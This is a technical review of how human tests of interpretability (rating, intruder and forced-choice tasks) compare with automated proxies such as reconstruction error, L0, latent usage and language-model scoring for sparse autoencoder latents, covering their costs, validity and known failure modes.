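# Automated metrics as substitutes for human judgement of interpretability

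## Human tests of interpretability and why they are replaced

Interpretability research tries to describe what goes on inside a neural network in terms a person can understand. Researchers usually break the network, or a record of its behaviour, into small parts and then look for what each part responds to. A large network yields thousands or even millions of parts, and only some of them make sense to a reader. The obvious way to find out which is to show them to people, but that is slow, so researchers often use a proxy metric, a number that a computer calculates in place of the human judgement. Whether the metric is a good substitute depends on what that judgement consists of, and people have measured it in several ways that are not equivalent.

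### What the reader is judging

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. A neuron often stands for more than one thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

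A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling those combinations apart. It is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. One half of it, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds x from the few that are not zero:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction in activation space, each f(x) is how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. A latent is one unit of the autoencoder, with its direction and strength. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents this way. The training procedure penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and having many latents active at once, and it uses no human judgement.

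Many papers call the latents "features". *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a release of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 language models, uses "latent" for a direction that the autoencoder has learned and "feature" for a concept that the language model supposedly represents. The distinction is useful because every trained autoencoder has latents, but it takes a test to find out whether a given latent corresponds to any concept.

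One latent from the 2023 work fires on Arabic script. An online summary of that work, *Towards Monosemanticity Decomposing Language Models With Dictionary Learning*, notes that this latent does not fire on "ال", the Arabic for "the", because another latent fires mostly on that. When the researchers switched the Arabic latent on by hand, the model gave Arabic characters higher scores as the next token. "Arabic script" is therefore a good but imperfect label for this latent.

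Nobody can judge whether a latent is interpretable by looking at its direction, which is just a list of numbers. Readers are instead given examples, typically passages in which the latent fires, with the relevant tokens marked. Similar tests use examples for neurons in image networks (a set of images), topics (a list of words), clusters of documents (a few of their members), and clusters of model components (examples of what those components respond to). The reader has to decide whether the examples belong together and, in stricter tests, demonstrate that they do.

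### Four ways of asking

Rating is the least demanding human test. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters saw latents in random order without knowing which autoencoder each came from. They looked for an explanation of each latent's behaviour, especially on its strongest examples, wrote down any they found, and chose "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" for whether the latent was interpretable. Crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) scored each latent or neuron from 0 to 100. Raters in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) described sets of generated images in their own words and then scored them from 1 to 4. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of written interpretations of 40 latents, with a rating of 4 or more counting as a pass.

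The standard for interpretability also varies between studies. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of its authors did the rating, and their standard was roughly a clear pattern in all 20 of the strongest examples and in randomly drawn weaker ones. A rating has no right answer and therefore no chance level. A rater who finds patterns everywhere will give high ratings, and only another rater's disagreement could reveal this.

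In a second format, the annotator has to use the label. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, built a version for topic models and document clusters, modelled on how social scientists sort texts into categories. The annotator reads seven documents and fifteen keywords from one cluster and names the category. The annotator then rates seven more documents, one at a time, from 1 ("No, it doesn't fit") to 5 ("Yes, it fits"), and finally ranks them by how typical they are. One of these seven is a control that has almost nothing to do with the cluster. If the cluster means something to people, their ranking should resemble the order the clustering method produced. Random answers would have an average correlation of zero with that order.

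For latents, a reader can directly predict whether the latent fires on a text. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators each made 450 such predictions across 30 latents. The chance level of a yes-or-no prediction depends on the mix of texts. If the latent fires in half of them, a coin toss is right 50% of the time. If it fires in one out of twenty, a person can be right 95% of the time by always answering "no", without understanding the latent at all.

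The intruder test needs no label. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced it for topic models, which are statistical models that describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probable words. People see the five most probable words of a topic and a sixth that does not belong, in shuffled order, and pick the odd one out. In {dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow}, nearly everybody picks "apple". In {car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire}, the words have no clear connection, so people guess and are right about 17% of the time. The intruder has to be improbable in the topic under test, or it might belong there, and probable in some other topic, or people would spot it merely because it is rare. The topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder. In a companion task, people see the title and opening of a document with four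 topics, three of which the model assigned to it, and pick the one that does not belong. Guessing is right 25% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied the intruder test to latents. The reader sees five passages of 32 tokens. The latent fires at roughly the same strength in four of them. The fifth, the intruder, comes from passages that activate other latents but not this one. Marks show the tokens on which the latent fires, and the intruder has a similar number of marks on random tokens so that the marks do not reveal it. A reader guessing at random would pick the intruder 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose left labels out because they count a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell firing from non-firing examples, even if the person cannot put that meaning into a sentence.

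The standard format for image networks is a two-way forced choice. Borowski and colleagues (2020) used it in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to measure how much example images help people predict a unit's activations. In the larger version in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), a participant sees two sets of nine reference images, one on each side of the screen. One set strongly activates the unit, and the other comes from the opposite end of its range. Two new images, one from each end, appear in the middle, and the participant picks the one that goes with the strongly activating set. A participant who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average. The instructions describe the task only as judging which set fits better, so the participant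 doesn't need to know what a unit is.

### What it costs

The smallest autoencoders in *Gemma Scope 2* have 16,000 latents. If a person tested each latent in ten half-minute trials, one of these autoencoders would take a little over 1,300 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. McDougall and colleagues released autoencoders for every layer of five language models, some of them with a million latents. Testing one of those would take more than 80,000 hours, or about forty working years.

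Half a minute is a guess. Zimmermann and colleagues paid $2.79 for a session of about 50 image trials, aiming at $15 an hour, which allows about 13 seconds a trial, but people take in a picture faster than five passages of text. Ten trials are also too few to measure a single latent's accuracy well, since the standard error can reach 16 percentage points. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted a standard error of about 10 points, so they collected 30 answers per unit. They estimated that doing this for all of the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet, an image network then nearly ten years old, would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000.

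Checking a written explanation thoroughly costs more still. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that testing one explanation of one neuron against every image in a dataset, with three raters per image, costs around $600. They cut this by a factor of about 150, to around $4, by choosing which images to show and combining the raters' answers more effectively. At that rate, testing one explanation for each of 16,000 latents would still cost about $64,000. The saving also relies on SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to predict which images are most useful for people to rate, so the test no longer depends on human judgement alone.

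In practice, researchers test only a sample. Hoyle and colleagues tested eight of the fifty topics in each model they fitted, because covering them all would have been "cost-prohibitive". Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, a comparison of three kinds of sparse autoencoder, collected 405 human ratings over 81 autoencoders, or five latents from each. In the automated part of the study, a language model scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders. A small sample can show that one method is better than another on average if the difference is large, but it can't show which of 16,000 latents to rely on, because that requires a score for every latent. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) automated the forced-choice task itself, using a program that measures which image is more similar to the reference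 set.

### What a substitute has to get right

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding, has real people do a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the help of a model's explanations. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but gives them a simpler task, and Doshi-Velez and Kim place the intruder test here. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and instead measures a formal property, such as the model's sparsity, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation.

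Under this scheme, nearly all the human tests above, such as finding the apple among the farm animals, are already stand-ins for the tasks people do in practice. Studies nearer the top level exist but are small. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had five doctoral students explore a text classifier using a tool built on a sparse autoencoder, mainly to assess the tool's usability. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept formal proxies, and consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question. They also allow them where a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. The validity of a proxy therefore depends on how well it matches a simple task with people, and ultimately on how well that task matches a real one, so researchers have to check both.

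Such a check involves two properties that are easily confused, reliability and validity. A metric is reliable if it gives the same result when irrelevant things change, such as the rater, the random seed or the wording of a prompt. It is valid if it measures what people use it to measure. The number of letters in a latent's examples is perfectly reliable but would be useless as a measure of interpretability.

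Human tests of interpretability can fail because raters make mistakes or because the tests cover too narrow a range of examples. Oikarinen and colleagues found that crowdworkers mislabelled about 13% of images even for plain concepts such as "lizard". This error rate is a bigger problem when the concept is rare. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a lizard, a rater with that error rate will label about 9 of them correctly and about 129 of the others as lizards by mistake. Using more raters can fix this, but it can't fix the second problem Oikarinen and colleagues raise, that most studies test only whether an explanation fits the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. A neuron that fires only on dalmatians would get a perfect score for the label "animal", because all the images shown would be of animals, even though other animals do not activate it. Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar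 problem. When they drew the two test images from slightly less extreme activations, accuracy fell steeply, and units that people had found easy to interpret at the extremes did not reliably stay easy.

To compare a proxy with people, researchers score the same items both ways and measure how well the scores agree. They usually report a correlation between -1 and 1, where 0 means no relation of the kind measured. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

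Suppose people give four latents scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and a metric gives them 1, 2, 3 and 40. The order is identical, so the Spearman and Kendall correlations are both 1, but the Pearson correlation is 0.86 because the last score is far from the line through the other three. If the metric swaps the first two latents, Spearman drops to 0.8 and Kendall to 0.67, so a Kendall figure in one paper and a Spearman figure in another are not directly comparable. None of the three changes when a constant is added to every score. A metric that puts every latent 20 points below the human score therefore correlates perfectly with people, but it would mislead anyone who used it to decide which latents pass a fixed threshold.

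AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when the truth is yes or no, such as whether a latent fires in a text. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text in which the latent fires gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text in which it does not, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike the percentage of correct answers, AUROC does not rise just because firing is rare.

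### Three views of what to measure

Researchers disagree about what should replace the human reader. Some think it is enough to measure how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, how few latents it needs, and how evenly it uses them. They reason that if a network is built from sparse features, an autoencoder with a better sparse fit should come closer to finding them. These measurements are also very easy to compute. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured quantity to guide their work, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but reported in 2023 that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory".

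Others would keep the human tests but have a language model take them. The model can read the examples, write the label and look for the intruder at a scale that no group of annotators could match. Paulo and Belrose defend this approach, but they hold that human evaluation remains the gold standard and that a language model's judgements are valid only insofar as they correlate strongly with people's, which experiments can test.

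The third view is that an explanation should be judged only by its success in use, such as in steering a model, editing it or catching a fault. Drawing on the philosophy of science, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *Evaluating Explanations* that plausible explanations of a network have turned out to be incomplete or wrong about its internals. One test they discuss is pragmatic utility, meaning whether an explanation helps with some further task that researchers care about. On this view, a high score on the intruder test counts for little, since people can recognise a pattern in a latent's examples even if the network does not use it.

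## The case for statistics of the fit: reconstruction, sparsity and usage

A program can calculate reconstruction error, sparsity and usage from the autoencoder and a sample of text, without labels or human readers. These statistics are therefore an attractive proxy for human judgement, provided that a good fit correlates with interpretable latents.

### Why a good fit might mean real features

Measuring reconstruction error takes one pass of the autoencoder over some text, which training already does at every step. The error is averaged over so many tokens that it barely changes from one sample of text to another. Researchers can also optimise it directly, which they can't do with a human rating, because calculus gives the effect of each weight on the error and training can adjust the weights to reduce it.

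This would only help if the error were related to features, so the case also needs a theoretical argument. Suppose a network represents cats and rain as two perpendicular directions. A text about cats has the coordinates (3, 0) and a text about rain has (0, 3). Turning both axes by 45 degrees changes these to (2.1, −2.1) for the cat text and (2.1, 2.1) for the rain text. Both sets of coordinates rebuild the activations perfectly, so the reconstruction error is the same, even though neither of the new axes stands for cats or for rain. Counting the non-zero coordinates does distinguish the two sets, because each text has one on the original axes and two on the turned axes.

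*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, makes the same argument for any number of directions. A dense code may reconstruct just as well after a rotation, but a penalty on dense codes favours the axes along which the data are sparse. The classical proofs assume that the directions are fixed and that the data are sparse combinations of them. In interpretability research, the autoencoder has to learn the directions, and nobody knows in advance whether a language model's activations have this form.

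The argument does work on artificial data. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built 100-dimensional activations from 50 features, with an average of 11 present at a time. An autoencoder trained to use 11 latents at a time learned exactly those 50 features from the activations alone.

Real data have no list of true features to compare with, but researchers can at least check that learning the directions improves the fit. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with a version whose decoder directions were random and fixed, using AlphaEarth and Tessera, two sets of numerical descriptions of places on Earth. With 16 latents active, the random directions left 22% of the variation in AlphaEarth unexplained, and the trained ones left only 2.7%. On Tessera the figures were 47% and 8.4%. But the random version still explained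 78% of the variation in AlphaEarth, so a fairly good fit does not by itself show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful directions.

These statistics have also often improved alongside measures of interpretability. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier improvements in reconstruction had gone along with better results on interpretability tests. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 autoencoders for *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations. As they enlarged the autoencoders from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction quality and interpretability scores given by a language model both generally rose. Some researchers treat the fit itself as evidence of interpretability. *CASL* (2026), which presents a method for interpreting image generators, reports reconstruction quality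 and sparsity "as indicators of interpretability".

### How researchers measure the fit

The squared error between an activation vector x and the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, and the mean squared error is the average of this over many tokens. It depends on how large the activations are. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), autoencoders for the image network DINOv3 have mean squared errors between 62 and 115, and those for another image network, SigLIP 2, have errors between 0.26 and 0.35. The two networks' activations may differ greatly in size, so the lower errors don't show that the SigLIP 2 autoencoders are hundreds of times better.

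Researchers therefore usually divide the error by that of a trivial competitor that always outputs the average activation x̄:

fraction of variance unexplained = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Explained variance is 1 minus the fraction of the activations' variance that the autoencoder leaves unexplained. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 50 from their mean, and the autoencoder's mean squared error is 5, that fraction is 5/50, or 10%, so the explained variance is 90%. An autoencoder that always output the mean would have an explained variance of 0%.

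L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Some training methods control it through a penalty, and others set it directly. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is k. Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the usual range. Since more active latents nearly always mean a smaller reconstruction error, researchers plot error against L0 and prefer the method with the smaller error at the same L0. Many papers call the best achievable curve the sparsity-reconstruction frontier.

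An error of a given size can matter a lot to the language model or not at all, depending on its direction. Loss recovered is an attempt to measure the damage. The researcher runs the model three times on the same text: once as normal, once with the reconstruction in place of the original activations, and once with zeros in their place. Each run gives a cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. The score is

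loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 10.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.21. The score is 6.79 / 7.0, or 97%, even though the model is 0.21 nats worse, which means it typically gives the correct token a probability about 19% lower than before. The score also depends heavily on how much the zeros raise the loss. If they had raised it to 17, the same reconstruction would have scored 98.5%.

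Explained variance can similarly overstate an autoencoder's quality. Language models produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, in certain dimensions and at certain token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these put between 70% and 99.9% of all the variance in a single direction in the middle layers of the models they studied. An autoencoder that rebuilds this direction well gets a high score even if it rebuilds the rest poorly. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the overall unexplained share. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

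This is a fault in how people calculate the number. A fairly simple remedy is to leave out the dominant direction and report the explained variance of what remains. Delisle and Tan also trained autoencoders on activations without that direction and added it back afterwards, which cut the error on the remaining variance by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 5% or less in the other models they tested. The problem's severity varies. In the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was about twice the overall figure.

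### What Gao and colleagues believed in 2024

The best-known large study of these statistics is *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents. For much of the paper, they treat mean squared error as other language-model research treats test loss. The error fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power, and TopK autoencoders had lower error than older designs at the same L0. They also put the reconstructions back into the language model and found that, as autoencoders grew at a fixed L0, lower error reliably came with a smaller loss of predictive quality.

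They wrote that their aim was "to find features useful for applications" rather than to improve the frontier, which "degenerates in the limit". An autoencoder with unlimited latents, only one of which may be active at a time, could have a separate latent for every activation vector that ever occurs. Its reconstruction would be perfect and its L0 as low as possible, but it would only be a list of the activations, with no structure to learn from.

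The opposite extreme is the identity function, which Marks and colleagues give as an example of a useless solution. An autoencoder with at least as many latents as the layer has neurons could copy each neuron's value into its own latent and back out with zero error, but the latents would have the same mixed meanings as the neurons. A limit on L0 rules this out, because copying uses as many latents as there are active neurons. A trivial solution can therefore achieve a perfect score on either statistic alone, so the argument for them depends on using both together with a limited number of latents.

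Gao and colleagues ran other tests on autoencoders between these extremes. They checked whether any single latent could predict the answers in each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling positive from negative reviews. They also checked whether a program could describe when a latent fires using short patterns of tokens, and whether switching a latent off changed only a few of the model's predictions. Autoencoders with more latents generally did better on all of these tests, in line with their smaller reconstruction error. Raising L0 also reduces the error, but it improved the results for the classification tasks and the effects on predictions only up to a point, and it made the token patterns describe the latents less well. Better fit therefore went with better or worse latents depending on how the researchers had achieved it.

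A very good score can hide problems, as Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder shows. It recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the formula above. They preferred to estimate the computing power needed to train a model that performs as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place, which was 10% of what GPT-4 had needed. They also reported that a large fraction of the autoencoder's latents, judged on random examples, did not yet stand for one thing.

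### How a wrong answer can fit better

The degenerate solutions are extreme cases that nobody would train on purpose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a less obvious failure at ordinary settings, using the same artificial data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. They compared an autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5 to one they built by hand from the 50 correct features and limited to the same L0. The trained autoencoder reconstructed the data better, with a mean squared error of 2.73 against 4.88, even though its latents were mixtures of several features.

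An autoencoder with too few latents available can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing features. Suppose features A and B are perpendicular and have strength 1 when present, A accompanies B half of the time, and the autoencoder may use only one latent. On inputs with B, a latent that points purely along B leaves a squared error of 1 when A is present and 0 when it is not, so 0.5 on average. A latent that points along B plus half of A leaves 0.25 in both cases, which halves the average error, but it no longer stands for B alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, when L0 is below the true value, the correct features are not even a local optimum, so training that starts there moves away from them.

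Anyone who compared the two autoencoders at an L0 of 5 by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. This is a serious problem for the frontier plot if, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe, most autoencoders in use have too low an L0. Their remedy is another statistic that needs no human reader, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Mixed latents have components in common and so point in more similar directions, and on the artificial data this average was lowest at the true L0. In the language model Gemma-2-2b, small groups of latents also identified known concepts best at the L0 this method picked.

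An autoencoder can explain a fair share of the variance and still have a poor set of latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four designs explained 71% of the variance in artificial data but recovered only 7–9% of the planted features. Karvonen and colleagues call the frontier between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder. "Necessary" may be too strong, since the correct features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment would have failed the requirement.

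Explained variance, L0 and loss recovered are also limited because they describe a whole autoencoder. Researchers can use them to rank two training methods, but not to decide which of 16,000 latents to trust. Firing frequency, in contrast, can be measured for each latent.

### Dead latents and uneven shares

Measures of usage detect waste, such as dead latents, which have stopped firing. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens. By that standard, up to 90% of latents died in their experiments when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this effectively by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by also training dead latents to predict whatever the live latents had failed to reconstruct. In their autoencoder with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead at the end of training.

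Dead latents make the reconstruction worse and use up computing power. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, calls them "wasted capacity" and a sign of trouble in training. They have no firing examples to interpret, so a high count means the useful dictionary is smaller, but it is no evidence about the remaining latents. The count also depends on how much text the researcher tested. One latent in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) represents a raised half of the diaphragm and fired on 159 of 500,000 samples. In a test on 3,000 samples, it would have a nearly 40% chance of never firing and being counted as dead.

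To see all latents at once, researchers draw a histogram of firing density, the share of tokens on which each latent fires, usually on a logarithmic scale. A separate hump at the far left means many latents are nearly dead, and one at the far right means many fire almost all the time. Bricken and colleagues found more than one hump in 2023, whereas Gao and colleagues later found a single one, roughly bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) takes a smooth histogram without dead latents as a sign of "stable and well-utilized sparse feature representations". It also counts as confirmation that the average latent fires on 0.78% of tokens, but the autoencoder keeps 32 of its 4,096 latents on every token, so the average would be 0.78% whatever the latents had learned.

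For clusters and codes, where each input belongs to exactly one group, a single number can summarise the whole distribution. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the shares of the inputs in n clusters. The common measures are

- entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is highest when all shares are equal;
- normalised entropy, H / ln n, which rescales this to run from 0 to 1;
- perplexity, e^H, the number of equally large clusters that would have the same entropy;
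- the Gini coefficient, Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2n, which is 0 for equal shares and approaches 1 when a single cluster out of many holds everything.

Here is what they give for four clusters with equal shares and for four with one dominant cluster:

| Shares | Entropy | Normalised entropy | Perplexity | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 2.6 | 0.45 |

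Balance is desirable because a clustering can collapse. If every input lands in the same cluster, perplexity is 1 and the clustering gives no information about the inputs. Moving away from collapse is an improvement, but this does not mean that more balance is always better.

Whether a balanced partition is better depends on the data. Suppose the inputs are 1,000 records of an AI agent at work. In 700 of them it does its routine task, and the other 300 divide equally among three kinds of unusual behaviour. The correct partition has shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, but every measure in the table gives it a worse score than four clusters of 250, which would score perfectly. The routine records would occupy at least three of those equal clusters, leaving at most one for all three kinds of unusual behaviour. A researcher who chose the balanced partition would lose the distinctions that were probably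 the reason for clustering the records.

### Whether usage goes with interpretability

The same question arises for latents that fire very often, which are called dense. The threshold is 1% in *From Activation to Intervention* and 10% in much of the work on language models, so counts of dense latents from different papers are rarely comparable. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that are usually absent, so a latent that fires on a third of all tokens looks like a failure.

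Gao and colleagues had some evidence for this suspicion. They trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 small, and many latents became dense when 256 were allowed to be active at once, and more clearly when 512 were. They suspected that the autoencoder was no longer learning sparse features and had begun to use latents as the directions in which the activations vary most. These latents seemed "noticeably less interpretable", though they call this remark anecdotal. Their automatic description of token patterns gave the opposite result at the densest setting, but trivially so, because a pattern that matches nearly everything will usually be right about a latent that fires nearly everywhere.

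They also looked at the densest latents of several more ordinary autoencoders by hand, and these did have recognisable roles. The two densest always tracked position, one firing more and more towards the end of a passage and the other towards the beginning. Another responded to repetitive text such as lists of dates, though on random examples it usually looked like noise.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents are an accident of training. They took an autoencoder for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, found the directions that its dense latents cover, and removed those directions from the model's activations. A new autoencoder trained on the remaining activations had almost no dense latents. As a control, they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, and the autoencoder trained on those activations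 learned dense latents again. The density therefore comes from the activations, and an autoencoder without dense latents would miss part of what the activations contain.

They then sorted dense latents by what they do. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Some fire on words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs, and others raise or lower the scores of all next tokens that begin with a certain letter. A fourth group changes how confident the model's prediction is but has little effect on which token it ranks highest. A fifth reconstructs the direction of greatest variance. The last group seems to represent whatever the current text is mainly about, so the same latent can correspond to healthcare in one document and casinos in another.

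The title claims a little more than the evidence supports. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they think some of the others may be noisy blends of sparse features. A latent can also have a function that people can't read from examples. Sun and colleagues say the latents that regulate confidence are hard to interpret from the tokens on which they fire. To test the latents that follow a text's main topic, they strengthened a latent, let the model continue a text, and asked a language model to judge whether the continuation matched the latent's examples. For the most responsive latents, the judge rated the match unclear in at most about 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. Standard interpretability tests use examples from many texts, so these latents would probably fail them.

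This helps explain a result from Jedryszek and Crook (2026), *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, on a network that predicts the structure of proteins from their amino acids. They ran the intruder test with a language model as the judge and protein fragments in place of text passages. Their first sample of latents fell in a high-frequency band, where "almost no latent is crisply interpretable", though they give no figure. They then tested 141 latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, and the judge reached 50% accuracy on 17 of them, against a chance level of 20%.

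Latents that fired often were rarely interpretable in this study, but 88% of those in the lower band failed too, so a low firing rate does not guarantee interpretability. The study is also unusual in two ways. Its autoencoder keeps 256 of 2,048 latents active, so the average latent is active on 12.5% of amino acids and would count as dense by Sun and colleagues' standard. The judge, a language model, relied mainly on whether the marked amino acids were of the same kind, and a rule that compared only their composition did slightly better. A latent that follows a protein's shape might therefore fail even if a biologist could make sense of it.

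Other results show no clear relation between usage and interpretability. The radiology study reports no correlation between how often a latent fires and how well a language model could use its description to detect where it fires, although some of the best-described latents fired rarely. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared three ways of computing a sparse code for GPT-2. One left 11% of latents dead, another 22%, and the third none. A language model tested 500 latents from each, and the paper reports comparable interpretability despite these differences.

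Frequency can also distort the comparison of two methods. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) restricted every latent to 0 or 1, so that how strongly it fired could no longer carry information. Reconstruction got worse and interpretability scores improved, which seems to be evidence against judging autoencoders by their fit. But the binary autoencoders also had more uninterpretable latents that fired extremely often. When Quirke and colleagues adjusted the scores for frequency, the ordinary autoencoders came out slightly ahead.

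There is very little evidence from human readers. Gao and colleagues' remark about dense latents is a researcher's impression, and the protein and radiology studies used language models as judges. No published study seems to report how well a usage statistic agrees with human ratings of the same latents or clusters.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?*, ran a controlled test of balance in recommender systems that give every product or video a short code and predict the code of the next item a user will want. The test is only an analogy, since it measured recommendation quality and no person reads the codes. They kept the recommender the same and changed only the method that assigns the codes, using four methods on three datasets. The first symbol of each code can take 256 values, and on a dataset of video games its perplexity ranged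 from 82 for the least balanced method to 251 for the most balanced. Across all settings, the correlation between balance, measured by normalised entropy, and recommendation quality was −0.02.

One pair of methods differed only in a training term that encourages balance. Adding the term raised normalised entropy by about 0.11 and changed the quality score by at most 0.002. That change is less negligible than it sounds, because the scores in these experiments were mostly between 0.01 and 0.03. Twelve combinations of method and dataset are also too few to exclude a moderate relation between entropy and quality. Chen and colleagues conclude that usage statistics are good for detecting a collapsed code but are a poor target when the code has not collapsed. The same conclusion would suit dead and dense latents.

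## The case for letting a language model score explanations

A program can compute reconstruction error, L0 and usage balance without any record of what the latents respond to. Researchers who score explanations instead consider a latent interpretable if someone who studies its examples can describe what it does, and someone else can use only that description to predict where it will fire. A language model can both write the description and make the predictions.

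A language model can score an explanation by testing its predictions, which can turn out to be wrong, unlike a rater's impression that a pattern looks clear. Each latent gets its own score, which reconstruction error can't provide. The method is also cheap. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one such test, called fuzzing, would cost about $6,800 for a million latents. People would need more than 80,000 hours to score as many. All this assumes that language models judge explanations roughly as people do.

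### From examples to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the method for single neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what each neuron in GPT-2 responds to, then use the explanation to predict the neuron's activations. They published the explanations and scores for every neuron, and OpenAI described the explanations as "imperfect" in its announcement of the same title. Paulo and colleagues adapted the method to sparse autoencoders and released their software.

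To collect texts on which each latent fires, they first ran 10 million tokens of web text through the language model and recorded the activations. In an autoencoder with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the latents in each layer never fired on this sample. Those latents have no examples, so they get neither an explanation nor a score.

A language model called the explainer then writes a description of each latent. Paulo and colleagues gave it 40 passages of 32 tokens per latent, with marks around the tokens on which the latent fires and the strength of each activation listed underneath. A second language model, the scorer, receives the description and a set of new texts, but not the activations. It predicts where the latent fires, and a program compares the predictions with the actual activations. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues tested each latent on 100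 texts in which it fires, spread evenly from its weakest to its strongest activations, and 100 in which it does not.

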